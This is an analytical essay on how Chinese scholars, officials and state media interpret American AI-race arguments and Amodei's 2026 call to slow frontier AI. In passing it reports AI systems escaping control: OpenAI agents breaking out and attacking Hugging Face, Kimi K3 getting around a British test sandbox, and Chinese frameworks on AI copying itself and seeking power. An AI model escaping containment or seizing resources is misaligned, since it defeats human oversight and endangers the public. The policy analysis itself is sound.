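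The third indicator is hard to define. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, so officially approved messages about ambition were common long before any of these essays. The indicator would be useful only if it were limited to AGI or superintelligence, but that is difficult because the Chinese term for AGI is ambiguous.

The scheme also assumes that a worried government would censor more. It could instead let engineers and officials read every foreign forecast, since they would need to understand what the Americans were planning. Another commenter observed that the public record would look the same whether China's leaders were unaware of the danger or were discussing it offline. Censorship could also increase for unrelated reasons, because the range of sensitive subjects has kept growing under Xi. A sudden, uniform ban on foreign writing about AGI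 would still be worth noticing, especially if other evidence pointed the same way, but continued access is much less informative.

### A general audience and a specialist one

The omissions mostly affected people who followed AI through WeChat or finance sites. They learned that well-known Americans expected superintelligence within a few years and feared losing control of it, but heard much less about stolen model weights, the overthrow of the Party or the importance of denying China chips. Researchers, investors and policy advisers who read English could find all of this in the originals, and probably had colleagues who had already done so.

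The texts were therefore poorly suited to spreading fear of the United States among most Chinese readers, and American essays are unlikely to bring about a Chinese AGI programme by angering the public. The texts could still encourage haste, because an official or executive who believes that AI will soon automate research has a reason to spend more on AI even without an enemy.

The coverage also left out much of the case for restraint. Readers who never hear about the rivalry also miss the pause that China seeks in *AI 2027* and the advance warnings between governments that *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes. That makes it less likely that the coverage will help the two countries cooperate, as Duff hopes. He thinks official and unofficial talks between them can skip the basics, at least with participants who follow technology. Those participants may well know why an AI could escape control,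 but media summaries give them little help in judging whether American proposals for managing the danger are sincere.

The people with the best access to the full American argument are also those most likely to advise the government or run a laboratory. If the race narrative alarms Beijing, it will probably do so through them, and counting WeChat articles will not detect that influence. But people who read the argument don't necessarily believe it. H reads the same posts as engineers in San Francisco, yet he could name only one Chinese founder he considered genuinely committed to AGI, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek.

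## How Chinese scholars and officials interpret the race narrative

Chinese scholars of international relations write a good deal about an AI race with the United States, but they rarely name the American essays that argue for one. They mostly respond to presidents, official plans and export controls. Six interpretations recur in what Chinese scholars, commentators and officials have published since late 2024, and several people hold more than one.

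### Few direct replies

Nine days after the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its 2024 report, the state newspaper *China Daily* ran a response, *US report on China slammed* (2024) by Xu and Yang, in which experts said the report made Washington seem weak and on the defensive. The article began with the restrictions the commission wanted on trade, industries and consumer products, and with subjects that Beijing calls red lines. These were familiar grievances, and the commission's proposed Manhattan Project for AGI was only one of its 32 recommendations. The closest thing to an official answer to *Superintelligence Strategy* was the think-tank discussion that Duff found.

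Chinese analysts probably knew about the American writing, even though few replied to it. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University, which also does research for the Foreign Ministry, compiles digests of foreign writing. Its digest for 21–22 November 2024, two days after the commission reported, summarised a week-old American article warning that a "military-AI complex" would leave the government dependent on a few large companies (CISS, 2024). People who follow such articles almost certainly saw an official call for a Manhattan Project. They probably replied so little because they think a president's order matters more than an investor's essay or an advisory body's proposals. Some replies may also not be public. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, for example, is attached to the Ministry of State Security and writes much of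 its analysis only for officials.

The preference for official documents can still lead to misreadings. Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, wrote a chapter on AGI for a CISS collection, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* ("AI development, application and governance in China and the US") by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026). He dates systematic American planning for AGI to *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 Obama administration report, and traces it through a 2019 Trump order, a January 2025 order on AI infrastructure, the AI Action Plan and the Genesis Mission.

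But according to the 2016 report, general AI was at least decades away, and worries about it should have little influence on current policy. President Biden signed the infrastructure order of January 2025. Lu describes the Stargate data-centre project as the main way of carrying out that order, but Stargate was a private venture that OpenAI and its partners announced a week later, with Trump beside them. The Genesis Mission set no goal of reaching AGI. Lu presents the work of rival administrations and private companies as a single ten-year national plan, and he does not rely on Aschenbrenner to do so.

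### A reason to hold China back

Cai Cuihong, who studies American policy at Fudan University in Shanghai, makes the fullest case for the containment reading, which holds that American AI policy and arguments about AI serve to hold China back. She gave it to the Chinese news site Guancha on 10 August 2026, in *与美国AI竞争，中国遇到哪些困难？* (2026) ("What difficulties does China face in competing with the US on AI?"). Two days later, her university posted an English version of the Guancha piece, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026).

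Cai argues that the last three American administrations have all seen China as their most important strategic competitor in AI, and have widened restrictions on that basis. Trump's first administration targeted individual companies such as Huawei. Biden's identified what limits a country's AI and restricted each link in the supply chain, from chip design and manufacturing to software and high-bandwidth memory. Officials called this a "small yard, high fence", meaning tight protection for a few technologies, but the number of technologies covered kept growing. Trump's second administration also wants the rest of the world to adopt American chips, models and standards.

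She thinks talk of a "China threat" helps win support at home. Her example is a dispute over a data centre in Utah, where someone linked local opponents to China and the allegation turned out to have no evidence. In her view, the language of national security hid a quarrel over local interests.

Cai stops short of calling the race an excuse for containment. Her Fudan colleague Xin Qiang is blunter. He told the state-backed *Global Times* on 14 September that containing China was taking up more of Washington's attention while safety risked being pushed aside, and that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in existing advantages (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). The newspaper's editorial writers had already called Amodei's proposal to slow AI development a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s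 Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

Chinese state media often add that containment cannot work. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares official and public writing about DeepSeek in China and the United States. It describes a March 2025 Xinhuanet article that accused the United States of trying to strangle Chinese industry and said DeepSeek had shattered the illusion that chip controls could hold back Chinese AI. Cai is more cautious. She expects pressure to raise costs first, encourage domestic substitutes later, and perhaps produce a leap in capability after a long process. She thinks the gap could become entrenched if China responds with duplicated projects and low-grade substitutes. She therefore wants Beijing to develop basic research, frontier technology and industrial use together, and to build an open-source following abroad.

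Much in the American texts supports the containment reading, especially what Amodei and the commission recommend. But the chronology contradicts the claim that the AGI race was invented to justify the restrictions. Washington blacklisted Huawei in 2019 and began its chip controls in 2022, two years before *Situational Awareness*. The race narrative could have helped to keep or tighten the controls, but it has also been used to argue for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

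Cai knows that Washington has no single view. She notes that Nvidia wants to sell to China, Anthropic wants strict controls, and the Commerce Department has to weigh security against sales. The *Global Times* was less careful and presented Amodei's essay and remarks by Trump as parts of the same outlook, although Trump had just dismissed critics of AI as "very negative forces" and did not want to slow down.

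### A misleading picture of the technology

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, objects to the idea of a race. Her English-language essay of 12 May 2026 in *Beyond the AI Race* (Xiao 2026) makes three objections and names no American text.

The first objection is that the race narrative hides how interconnected the field is. Supply chains, researchers and open-source communities cross borders, and even the most advanced systems build on work from many countries. This is true, but American advocates of export controls also rely on this interdependence. Amodei can propose cutting off China's chips only because China depends on foreign suppliers. Two countries that depend on each other can still compete for control of the scarce parts of the field. Cai separates the parts more carefully than Xiao does. She says models spread easily, while chips, computing power and military applications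 remain scarce and strategically important.

Her second objection concerns incentives. If the aim is to win, companies and governments put speed first and disclose less, and working with the other side on risks becomes politically awkward. The two countries then duplicate each other's work and are more likely to overlook dangers. *AI 2027* makes the same argument through the story of its race ending.

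The third, which Xiao considers perhaps the most worrying, is that the narrative deepens mistrust. Officials who think that one side's gain is the other's loss will see even a precaution as a hostile move. AI makes this worse because a government with little trust and little time could mistake a malfunction caused by bad data or a technical error for sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* strengthens her point. If states practised the "preventive sabotage" that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, a government whose training run failed would have good reason to suspect its rival.

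Xiao calls the narrative "deeply misleading", but her second and third objections show only that it is harmful. If Aschenbrenner is right that a short lead in superintelligence could become permanent, the race is real, even if saying so is dangerous. Xiao does not address that possibility. Other scholars offer part of an answer. In *The AI Superpower Rivalry*, written for the foreign-affairs magazine *The Diplomat*, Chen, Chen and Huang expect many specialised and adaptable systems instead of one dominant architecture. Cai sees something important in the view of Gary Marcus, an American critic of large language models, that the two countries may keep overtaking each other. If they are right, neither country can win the race for good. But these are forecasts about technology, and a government that sees even a small chance of a permanent lead may still want to hurry.

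She considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommends starting with modest steps: technical exchanges on how to test AI for safety, exercises that simulate system failures, a shared vocabulary, and a way for the two governments to discuss incidents whose cause is unclear. She points out that the United States and the Soviet Union set up hotlines and agreed to arms control while they were rivals.

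### An expensive American bet

Di Dongsheng thinks the Americans are racing towards something that may not exist. He is deputy dean of international studies at Renmin University in Beijing and often talks with officials from the economic planning agency and several ministries. He made the argument in an essay published in Chinese in a Renmin monthly in September 2025, which the newsletter Sinification translated as *China's AI Strategy*.

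Di compares the American approach to AI to the Daoist search for immortality. He writes that the United States believes large models will one day suddenly reach enlightenment and become godlike, matching the best experts in every field and improving themselves ever faster. In his view, this is why Americans fear that China might get there first. Chinese AI, he writes, is more like an experienced craftsman who gets a little better at each trade. China's "AI plus" policy puts the technology into mines, ports, workshops and hospitals, where customers pay for it. When he visited MegaRobo, a company that automates laboratories for drug and chip makers, he was most impressed by a café in its factory where two robot arms could make a thousand drinks a day.

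His argument is partly financial. The American boom reminded him of the dot-com bubble in 1999, which he saw as a graduate student trying to sell "effective clicks" to internet companies. He thought few well-known AI companies apart from Nvidia had much prospect of profit. He also thought AI's abilities might keep approaching the singularity without ever reaching it, and that investors would eventually notice. He expected the mania to peak and collapse between 2026 and 2030, and recommended gold, silver and yuan in the meantime.

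Di treats the belief in a singularity as sincere, and as a comfort to an American industry under pressure from Chinese competitors. He does not make the more suspicious claim that Washington promotes superintelligence to trick China into wasting money, much as some people believe the Star Wars missile-defence programme of the 1980s tricked the Soviet Union.

Di is right that influential Americans expect something like a threshold. Michael Kuiken, a member of the commission, told Axios (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading toward AGI and that the United States had to be the first mover. But Kuiken was advising Congress, whereas Di attributes this outlook to the whole country. The official document Di discusses, the AI Action Plan, is mostly about construction, exports and technical standards.

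Di wants these for China too. He recommends using subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, "even at a loss if necessary", and likens the approach to Mao's strategy of surrounding the cities from the countryside. He rejects a race to superintelligence but proposes one for foreign markets. Chhabra also described such a race to the Senate three months later.

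The contrast between dreamers and craftsmen has weakened since Di wrote. Di himself listed DeepSeek as a Chinese company pursuing general AI. Xiao (2026), *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the US should jointly advance AI safety"), a *Foreign Policy* article that CISS posted in Chinese in September, reported that DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, had both recently spoken in public about AGI. Cai calls the idea that America does frontier research while China does applications "excessively binary". The American bet has also produced more than Di expected. OpenAI said on 1 September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that the model could open new routes to severe harm. A general-purpose model with that ability matters to governments whether or not its maker is profitable. Rebecca Arcesati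 of the Mercator Institute for China Studies suggests in her introduction to the translation that China may also have a bubble. She considers Xi Jinping's faith that AI can solve the country's problems no less messianic than the American faith in AI.

Lu draws the same contrast more calmly. He calls the American approach a "model-centred road", on which a few companies push capability as far as possible. The Chinese approach is a "general infrastructure road", on which the state builds computing networks, creates opportunities to use AI and leaves room for many technical methods. The American approach could produce breakthroughs faster but would be hard to redirect if the main method failed. The Chinese approach is steadier but harder to coordinate, and may be slow. Lu regards both as rational, and he notes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly set out the concept of AGI. On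 his account, China has hedged against AGI being far off or impossible, but would be in a worse position if it came soon.

### A story that makes money

Some Chinese commentators attribute the warnings to commercial interest. The *Global Times* made this case against Amodei in September 2026, in a report republished as People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). According to a summary, ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026), Liu Shaoshan, a director at the Shenzhen Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, suggested that Anthropic was worried about competition from Chinese open-source models and that restricting Chinese companies' access to American technology would protect its advantage. Liu wanted governance that keeps people in control of AI, and the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang called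 for communication and a consensus on safety among the main AI powers.

Anthropic's policy paper of 14 May, published in the month Trump and Xi met in Beijing, had drawn the same suspicion. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" because it recommended tougher measures against China instead of dialogue.

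*Beijing Review*, a state weekly for foreign readers, published a broader version of this argument in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026). It was written by Edemilson Paraná, a Brazilian sociologist, so it isn't evidence of what Chinese scholars think. Paraná accepts that the technological rivalry is real, but argues that competition with China has become a standard justification for huge investments in data centres, energy and chips, for light regulation, and for protecting leading American companies. He cites OpenAI's statement that the United States "can and must win" the race.

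American journalists have assembled much of the evidence for this reading. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes an advertisement from early 2025 in which Alexandr Wang told the new president that "America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a five-point plan for doing so. Wang, whose company sold data to AI developers, co-authored *Superintelligence Strategy* two months later. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against AI safety regulation, called a Chinese victory the greatest risk. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the commission's evidence for its crash programme "threadbare".

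The charge of commercial self-interest fits Andreessen better than Amodei. Andreessen used China to argue against regulation, while Amodei wants transparency rules that would bind his own company. Anthropic might well gain from weaker Chinese competitors, but Nvidia has a large financial interest in the opposite argument, that selling chips to China helps America. If a commercial interest were enough to discredit a claim, Chinese critics would have to ignore Nvidia as well. Commercial interest is also a hard way to explain Kokotajlo's forecast and the commission's report, since neither Kokotajlo nor the commission was selling a model. An interest is a reason to check what someone says about China, and the thin evidence in the commission's report shows that checking is worthwhile.

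### A warning China should heed

Huang Ping, assistant dean of public policy at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (Shenzhen), comes closest among Chinese writers to accepting the race narrative. On 8 July 2026 he published an article on a social media account run by a Shenzhen institute where he is deputy director. In *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’*, Zhou (2026) reported Huang's warning that China could lose its technological sovereignty and national security. Such a loss could even change who has the advantage over Taiwan.

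Huang blames China's own institutions. He argues that basic AI research and the best researchers are stuck in state universities and public institutes, where rigid bureaucratic targets stifle the somewhat chaotic creativity that breakthroughs need. He wants "unconventional" reforms to how China trains and funds AI talent. Leading technology companies would take over much of the basic research, and the state would strongly back open-source AI as an answer to expensive, closed American models.

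Ten months earlier, Zhou had sounded much less worried. He thought then that a capacity to keep innovating under pressure might matter more in the rivalry than breakthroughs, a view Sinification translated in *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question*. American products are at least as likely as American essays to have changed his mind, since he complains in the report about American models and their dominance of the market, and names no American essays.

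Huang's remedy is also very different from the nationalised Chinese research effort in *AI 2027*. He wants researchers to leave state institutions and work for many companies. He accepts that the loser could be knocked out, which is close to the American idea of a decisive strategic advantage, but his programme looks more like a reform of science funding than a Manhattan Project.

Many scholars partly agree with this but are less alarmed. In the Chinese journal article *超越“修昔底德陷阱”* ("Beyond the Thucydides Trap"), Cai questions the theory that a rising power and an established one tend towards war. She argues that AI intensifies the struggle for technology and standards, but that supply chains, common dangers and international communities of engineers restrain it. She calls the result "symbiotic competition". She advises China to improve its independent technology while taking part in global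 governance and international cooperation, so that it gains a lasting advantage without cutting itself off.

### A shared danger that needs joint rules

The view Chinese officials express most clearly is that everyone shares the risks of AI. Asked about Amodei's essay on 14 September 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that all parties should promote the open and inclusive development of AI, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hinder sound global governance. His words can be taken as the government's position more safely than those of anyone else quoted here. He criticised the tone of the American debate but did not say whether AGI was near or whether China wanted it.

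In *Shared safety responsibility*, a *China Daily* article published on 14 May, Cai (2026) argued that the harder each country tries to secure itself through a technological lead, the less secure both may become. She proposed exchanges on methods for testing models, reports of serious incidents, crisis communication and limits on AI in nuclear command. But she wrote that China would not accept one country's test results as an international standard, and that safety evaluation must not become "a pretext for intrusive audits" of model weights, training data or core engineering.

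That condition matters because some American proposals depend on inspection, including the openness about data centres in *Superintelligence Strategy* and the verified slowdown in *AI 2040*. Without looking closely at chips and training runs, it is hard to verify that nobody is training a more powerful system. Cai's rules would help with an accident or a misunderstanding, but they would do much less to reassure a government that its rival had stopped racing.

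Qi Haotian of Peking University discusses the military side in the CISS collection. He doesn't think the United States and China are in a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. He thinks their situation is potentially worse, because neither is content with the current balance and both want AI to shift it in their favour. Even the country that won the race could end up less secure.

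Qi also discusses a danger that Aschenbrenner presented as an American opportunity. Better AI could help a strong country find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces. The weaker country might then have to choose between using its weapons and losing them. Although he names no American essay, this is the collection's closest answer to the claim that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. He thinks stability may need extra protection, such as a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

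Qi wants an emergency channel used only to establish whether a dangerous AI anomaly is real, local, disguised or still spreading. Each side would quickly send basic facts, including when the event happened, what it affected, how confident the sender was about the cause, and what it had done to contain the problem. The two sides could discuss blame later. He adds that recognising a common risk will not by itself break the cycle of suspicion.

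The two governments have taken up some of this. Sun Chenghao, another contributor to the collection, traces the official contact to a first round of talks in Geneva in May 2024 and an agreement that November to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, which he would like other nuclear powers to join. When Xi and Trump met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to use the AI dialogue and to work together to prevent misuse. American officials spoke of a possible mechanism for communicating about serious incidents.

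### What foreign and Chinese readers are told

Some scholars write differently for English-language and Chinese readers. In her English essay, Xiao describes a problem that affects policymakers "in both countries". In her chapter for the Chinese collection a month later, she writes that American policy has moved from governing innovation to strategic competition, and that Washington needs to change its thinking. She portrays China as having repeatedly shown that it is open to dialogue.

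Cai is franker about China's weaknesses when speaking to a Chinese audience. She told *China Daily*'s readers that China had its own advantages "instead of playing catch-up". Three months later she told Guancha that Chinese models still trailed the best American ones, and she listed many shortages, including advanced chips, high-bandwidth memory, well-organised industrial data and experienced chip designers.

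| Text | Main readers | Main interpretation | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di, September 2025 | Chinese | Superintelligence is a costly American bet | Beijing, by subsidising exports of Chinese AI |
| Xiao, English essay, May 2026 | Foreign | The race narrative misleads and breeds mistrust | Both governments |
| Cai, *China Daily*, May 2026 | Foreign | The danger is shared | Both governments |
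| Xiao's chapter in Xiao and colleagues, June 2026 | Chinese | The danger is shared, but Washington treats AI as a contest | Both governments, with a change of thinking in Washington |
| Huang, reported by Zhou, July 2026 | Chinese | China could be knocked out | Beijing, by reforming research |
| Cai's interview with Guancha, August 2026 | Chinese, then translated | American restrictions keep widening | Beijing, by building capability; both governments on shared risks |
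| Xin, quoted by Chen, September 2026 | Foreign | Containing China is displacing safety | Washington |

When Chinese writers address foreigners, they mostly urge Washington or both governments to change, while for Chinese readers they more often recommend what Beijing should build. This is partly because advice on matters such as how China should fund its universities is of little use to Americans. But a foreigner who follows only *China Daily* and the *Global Times* will read much more about cooperation than about Chinese plans to compete.

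Chinese scholars also call for cooperation when writing for domestic readers. *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* ("A new stage in the US-China AI contest under Trump 2.0"), by Lu Chuanying and his Tongji colleague Cai Yue, appeared in the Chinese-language *Pacific Journal* in October 2025. Lu and Cai accused Washington of dropping ethics from its AI policy and expanding sanctions, but they saw considerable room to cooperate on safety, technical standards and the spread of intelligent weapons. They recommended that the two countries work more closely on risk research, look for civilian projects in which their strengths complement each other, and concentrate on crisis management in security matters.

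## When American safety warnings are read as containment

On 14 September 2026, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson in Beijing criticised "fear-mongering" when asked about an American call to slow AI development. But on the same day, China's internet regulator published a new version of its AI governance framework, which lists loss of human control, the danger the Americans had warned about, as a core risk.

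Chinese analysts read the warning as containment partly because the American who gave it also wanted to keep China behind. Aschenbrenner had already linked safety to keeping China behind in *The Free World Must Prevail*, where he argued in 2024 that every month of American lead would matter for safety.

### What Amodei proposed

Amodei made his call to slow down after an alarming summer. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of the company's systems and attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools to slow development if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among the signatories. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and said that neither it nor OpenAI,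 his previous employer, was acting responsibly.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, posted on 12 September, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. And he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, could take over the entire internet. He did not ask companies to stop training models. He wanted them to take enough time to make their models safe, and thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

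1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators access like that of its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent possible, and take the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously.

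Amodei wrote that the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises a passage in which he argued that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their companies' lead over Chinese projects. If they slowed by more, he argued, China could pull ahead, which "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world." *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted Washington to ban the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, stop smugglers, and restrict China's remote use of foreign data centres.

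If American companies are six months ahead, they can spend up to six months on safety before a Chinese project catches up, and less if they want to stay ahead. A longer lead would give them more time, and chip controls are one way to lengthen it, so for Amodei the controls are partly a safety measure. For a Chinese reader, the same reasoning means that America's time for caution depends on China being behind, and that every Chinese advance reduces it.

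### One passage, two audiences

Amodei could hardly have left China out of his essay. The day after it appeared, President Trump said that the United States was leading China in AI and that whoever wins the race "wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that losing the American edge would be a national security threat. Anyone who wants Washington to slow AI down needs an answer for them, and one answer is a slowdown no longer than the American lead. Amodei later told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down too.

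The arrangement that reassures Washington has the opposite effect in Beijing, because American companies would give up only the speed they could spare, while China would go without chips it needs. That gives a Chinese reader who already doubted the warning an explanation for why an American company would issue it. Anthropic's decision in September 2025 to shut out companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are in China or other restricted countries, a policy Chhabra described to the Senate with some pride, fits that explanation.

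Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control, yet treating the same AI as an obedient instrument of the state when he discusses China. This criticism is a little unfair, because Amodei writes that the Chinese projects would first risk losing control of their AI, and could dominate democracies militarily if they avoided that.

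His claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" those risks is a weaker part of the passage, because his main evidence for slowing down is that they had failed to prevent them. He says similar though less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. Chinese developers have had similar trouble. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 model got around a British government sandbox, a closed environment for testing. The essay would have been harder to dismiss as an attack on one country if it had treated loss of control as a failing of both.

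### The replies in September

In his brief answer for the Foreign Ministry, Guo Jiakun did not deny that AI might escape control or take a position on how fast anyone should build it. The commerce ministry was reportedly harsher. Stan, citing the *Global Times*, says it called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI".

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment read Beijing's response as a rejection of slowing down, but probably not a permanent one. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), he attributed the rejection to geopolitics and thought China's position might change as its companies saw more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

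The telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang criticized the proposal itself. He told the *Global Times* that Amodei accepts that slowing AI would eventually require China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and models and openly seeks a wider American lead. This is the most practical of the Chinese objections, because Amodei's third step depends on Beijing's cooperation and his chip policy gives Beijing a reason to refuse. Amodei could reply that the Soviet Union also signed arms control agreements with a country that restricted its trade, although those agreements did not require Moscow to accept a permanent second place.

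When Xin Qiang complained that containment was crowding out safety, he was criticizing Washington more than Amodei. In his interview with Chen Qingrui, he blamed American policymakers' worry that China will catch up faster if they slow development or tighten regulation. He added that a winner-takes-all approach makes it harder for the major powers to agree on common rules. His argument depends on the risks being real, since otherwise Washington's neglect of them would not matter much.

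Other experts saw no real disagreement between the Americans who wanted to slow AI down and those who refused. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a reprint of a *Global Times* article from late September, presents both positions as ways of containing China. The analyst Ma Jihua said that officials wanted to uphold American hegemony, while technology companies talked of slowing down in order to pressure China and keep it from closing the gap. He predicted that no company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the warnings a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not bought them an overwhelming advantage.

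Ma and Li are right that both camps want the United States to stay ahead, and Amodei says so openly. But the camps can share that goal and still have a real disagreement. Amodei and Johnson disagreed about whether companies should accept limits on their own work, and such limits would burden Anthropic. Ma and Li's argument is also very hard to refute. If Americans who want to go faster and Americans who want to go slower are both containing China, then nothing an American says about speed could count against the theory, and only actions that involve some sacrifice could.

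Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy that studies international trade, offered a less conspiratorial explanation. He said Americans assume "other countries will do to them what they would do to others". Analysts call it mirror imaging when people assume a rival reasons as they do. Under this explanation, the American fear could be sincere even if it is wrong about China.

Americans have also been suspicious of Amodei's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to go public. He concluded, on grounds that did not depend on China, that AI companies should not be left to regulate themselves.

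### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI on 13 September in *China Cyberspace*, the internet regulator's journal. News reports paired it with the Foreign Ministry's comments, but it came out only a day after Amodei's, so it was almost certainly not written as a reply. JRJ (2026), a Chinese finance site, carried Chen's six risks:

1. **Political security.** Hostile forces can use deepfakes, AI-written text and automated accounts to spread rumours cheaply and undermine China's political system and ideology.
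2. **Cyberattacks.** Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber mark a stage at which the search for software flaws becomes industrial and AI fights AI.
3. **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign agencies gather data with AI, and some Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign products.
4. **Technological monopoly.** Certain countries use blacklists, technology controls, industry standards and closed models to hold others back in the name of "national security".
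5. **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions get ahead of the law and make it unclear who is responsible.
6. **War.** Whoever has the better algorithms gains the initiative on the battlefield, as Chen thought the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran had shown.

None of the six is an AI that escapes human control, and the columnist Catherine Thorbecke pointed out in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that the essay does not mention human extinction. On the second point, though, Chen believed much of what Anthropic had said about its model's power. He put Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber on his list simply because they existed. Martin (2026) noted in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that he did not allege anyone had used them against China. Chen thought the danger was that Americans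 controlled such a model, whereas Amodei worried that eventually nobody would be able to control one.

The fourth point is the official version of the containment reading, which Chen lists with the others as one more security risk. In the opening of his essay, translated by Cowhig (2026) in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, he calls AI the main arena of global technological competition and a new one for rivalry between major powers. His remedy is for China to mobilise national resources and rely on itself, with security as a baseline requirement. A minister who cites Xi's instructions in a government journal is a good source on official priorities. But he naturally put subversion first, because his ministry's job is to catch spies and protect Party rule, while runaway AI is more the responsibility of the regulator that publishes the journal.

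### China's own work on loss of control

That regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had taken up the problem two years before Amodei's essay. In its first AI safety framework, released in September 2024, it said that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. According to the Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the September 2025 version added that AI might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. That version also made preventing loss of control a principle of governance, and an expert commentary on the regulator's website linked the principle to human survival.

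In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents. Developers are to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In July Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". The version of the framework published on 14 September focuses on agents and on AI in robots and other machines.

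This is more than talk, but it is not a plan to slow down. The framework is guidance without legal force. Unlike Amodei, China has not proposed placing evaluators inside companies, although its standards let developers commission outside safety assessments. Beijing may also have acknowledged the risk partly because addressing it involves measures the Party already likes. The government already registers and reviews chatbots, so it loses little by declaring that AI must stay under control.

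Chinese media had also passed on the warnings without much suspicion. On 10 September the state-run Guangming Online carried a *Global Times* report about three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Its headline, as translated in Cowhig's *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026), included the phrase "Doomsday Warning". Four days later the *Global Times* was attacking Amodei. By then the warning included a passage on keeping China behind. But it also came from a chief executive with a long record of lobbying for chip controls, so the passage doesn't fully explain the change in reaction.

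An earlier case suggests that it wasn't needed. In June, Anthropic proposed that several countries jointly slow or pause frontier AI, with verification. Writing on the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026), the commentator Hu Zhe called this fear marketing. He noted that the main authors came from Anthropic's policy team, and that the company had just been valued at $965 billion and had confidentially filed to go public. Hu still accepted that Mythos was extraordinarily good at finding software flaws. He concluded that China had to secure its own "AI sovereignty", because even banks in US-allied countries needed permission from Anthropic and Washington to use the model.

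### *Qiushi* on an intelligence explosion

*Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It said that in an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Sheehan called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay appeared on 16 November, three days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026).

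The essay does not call for slowing down, and it may express only the journal's own view. The editors would not print a warning about human survival that the leadership considered absurd, so its publication suggests that the idea has become acceptable, but not that anyone has decided to act on it. If the leadership wanted to prepare the country for a change of policy, more articles of this kind should follow, as they did in the Party press before the rules on recommendation algorithms. In January, *People's Daily* had run a conversation between its commentator Peng Fei and the AI researcher Zeng Yi about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. That was ten months before the essay, and two articles that far apart don't yet amount to a campaign.

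The essay's key term, 智能爆发, can mean an intelligence explosion, but some Chinese readers took it as a looser "intelligence burst", which might mean only a period of rapid progress. The Chinese term for AGI is similarly ambiguous, but the ambiguity matters less here because a threat to human survival is alarming under either translation.

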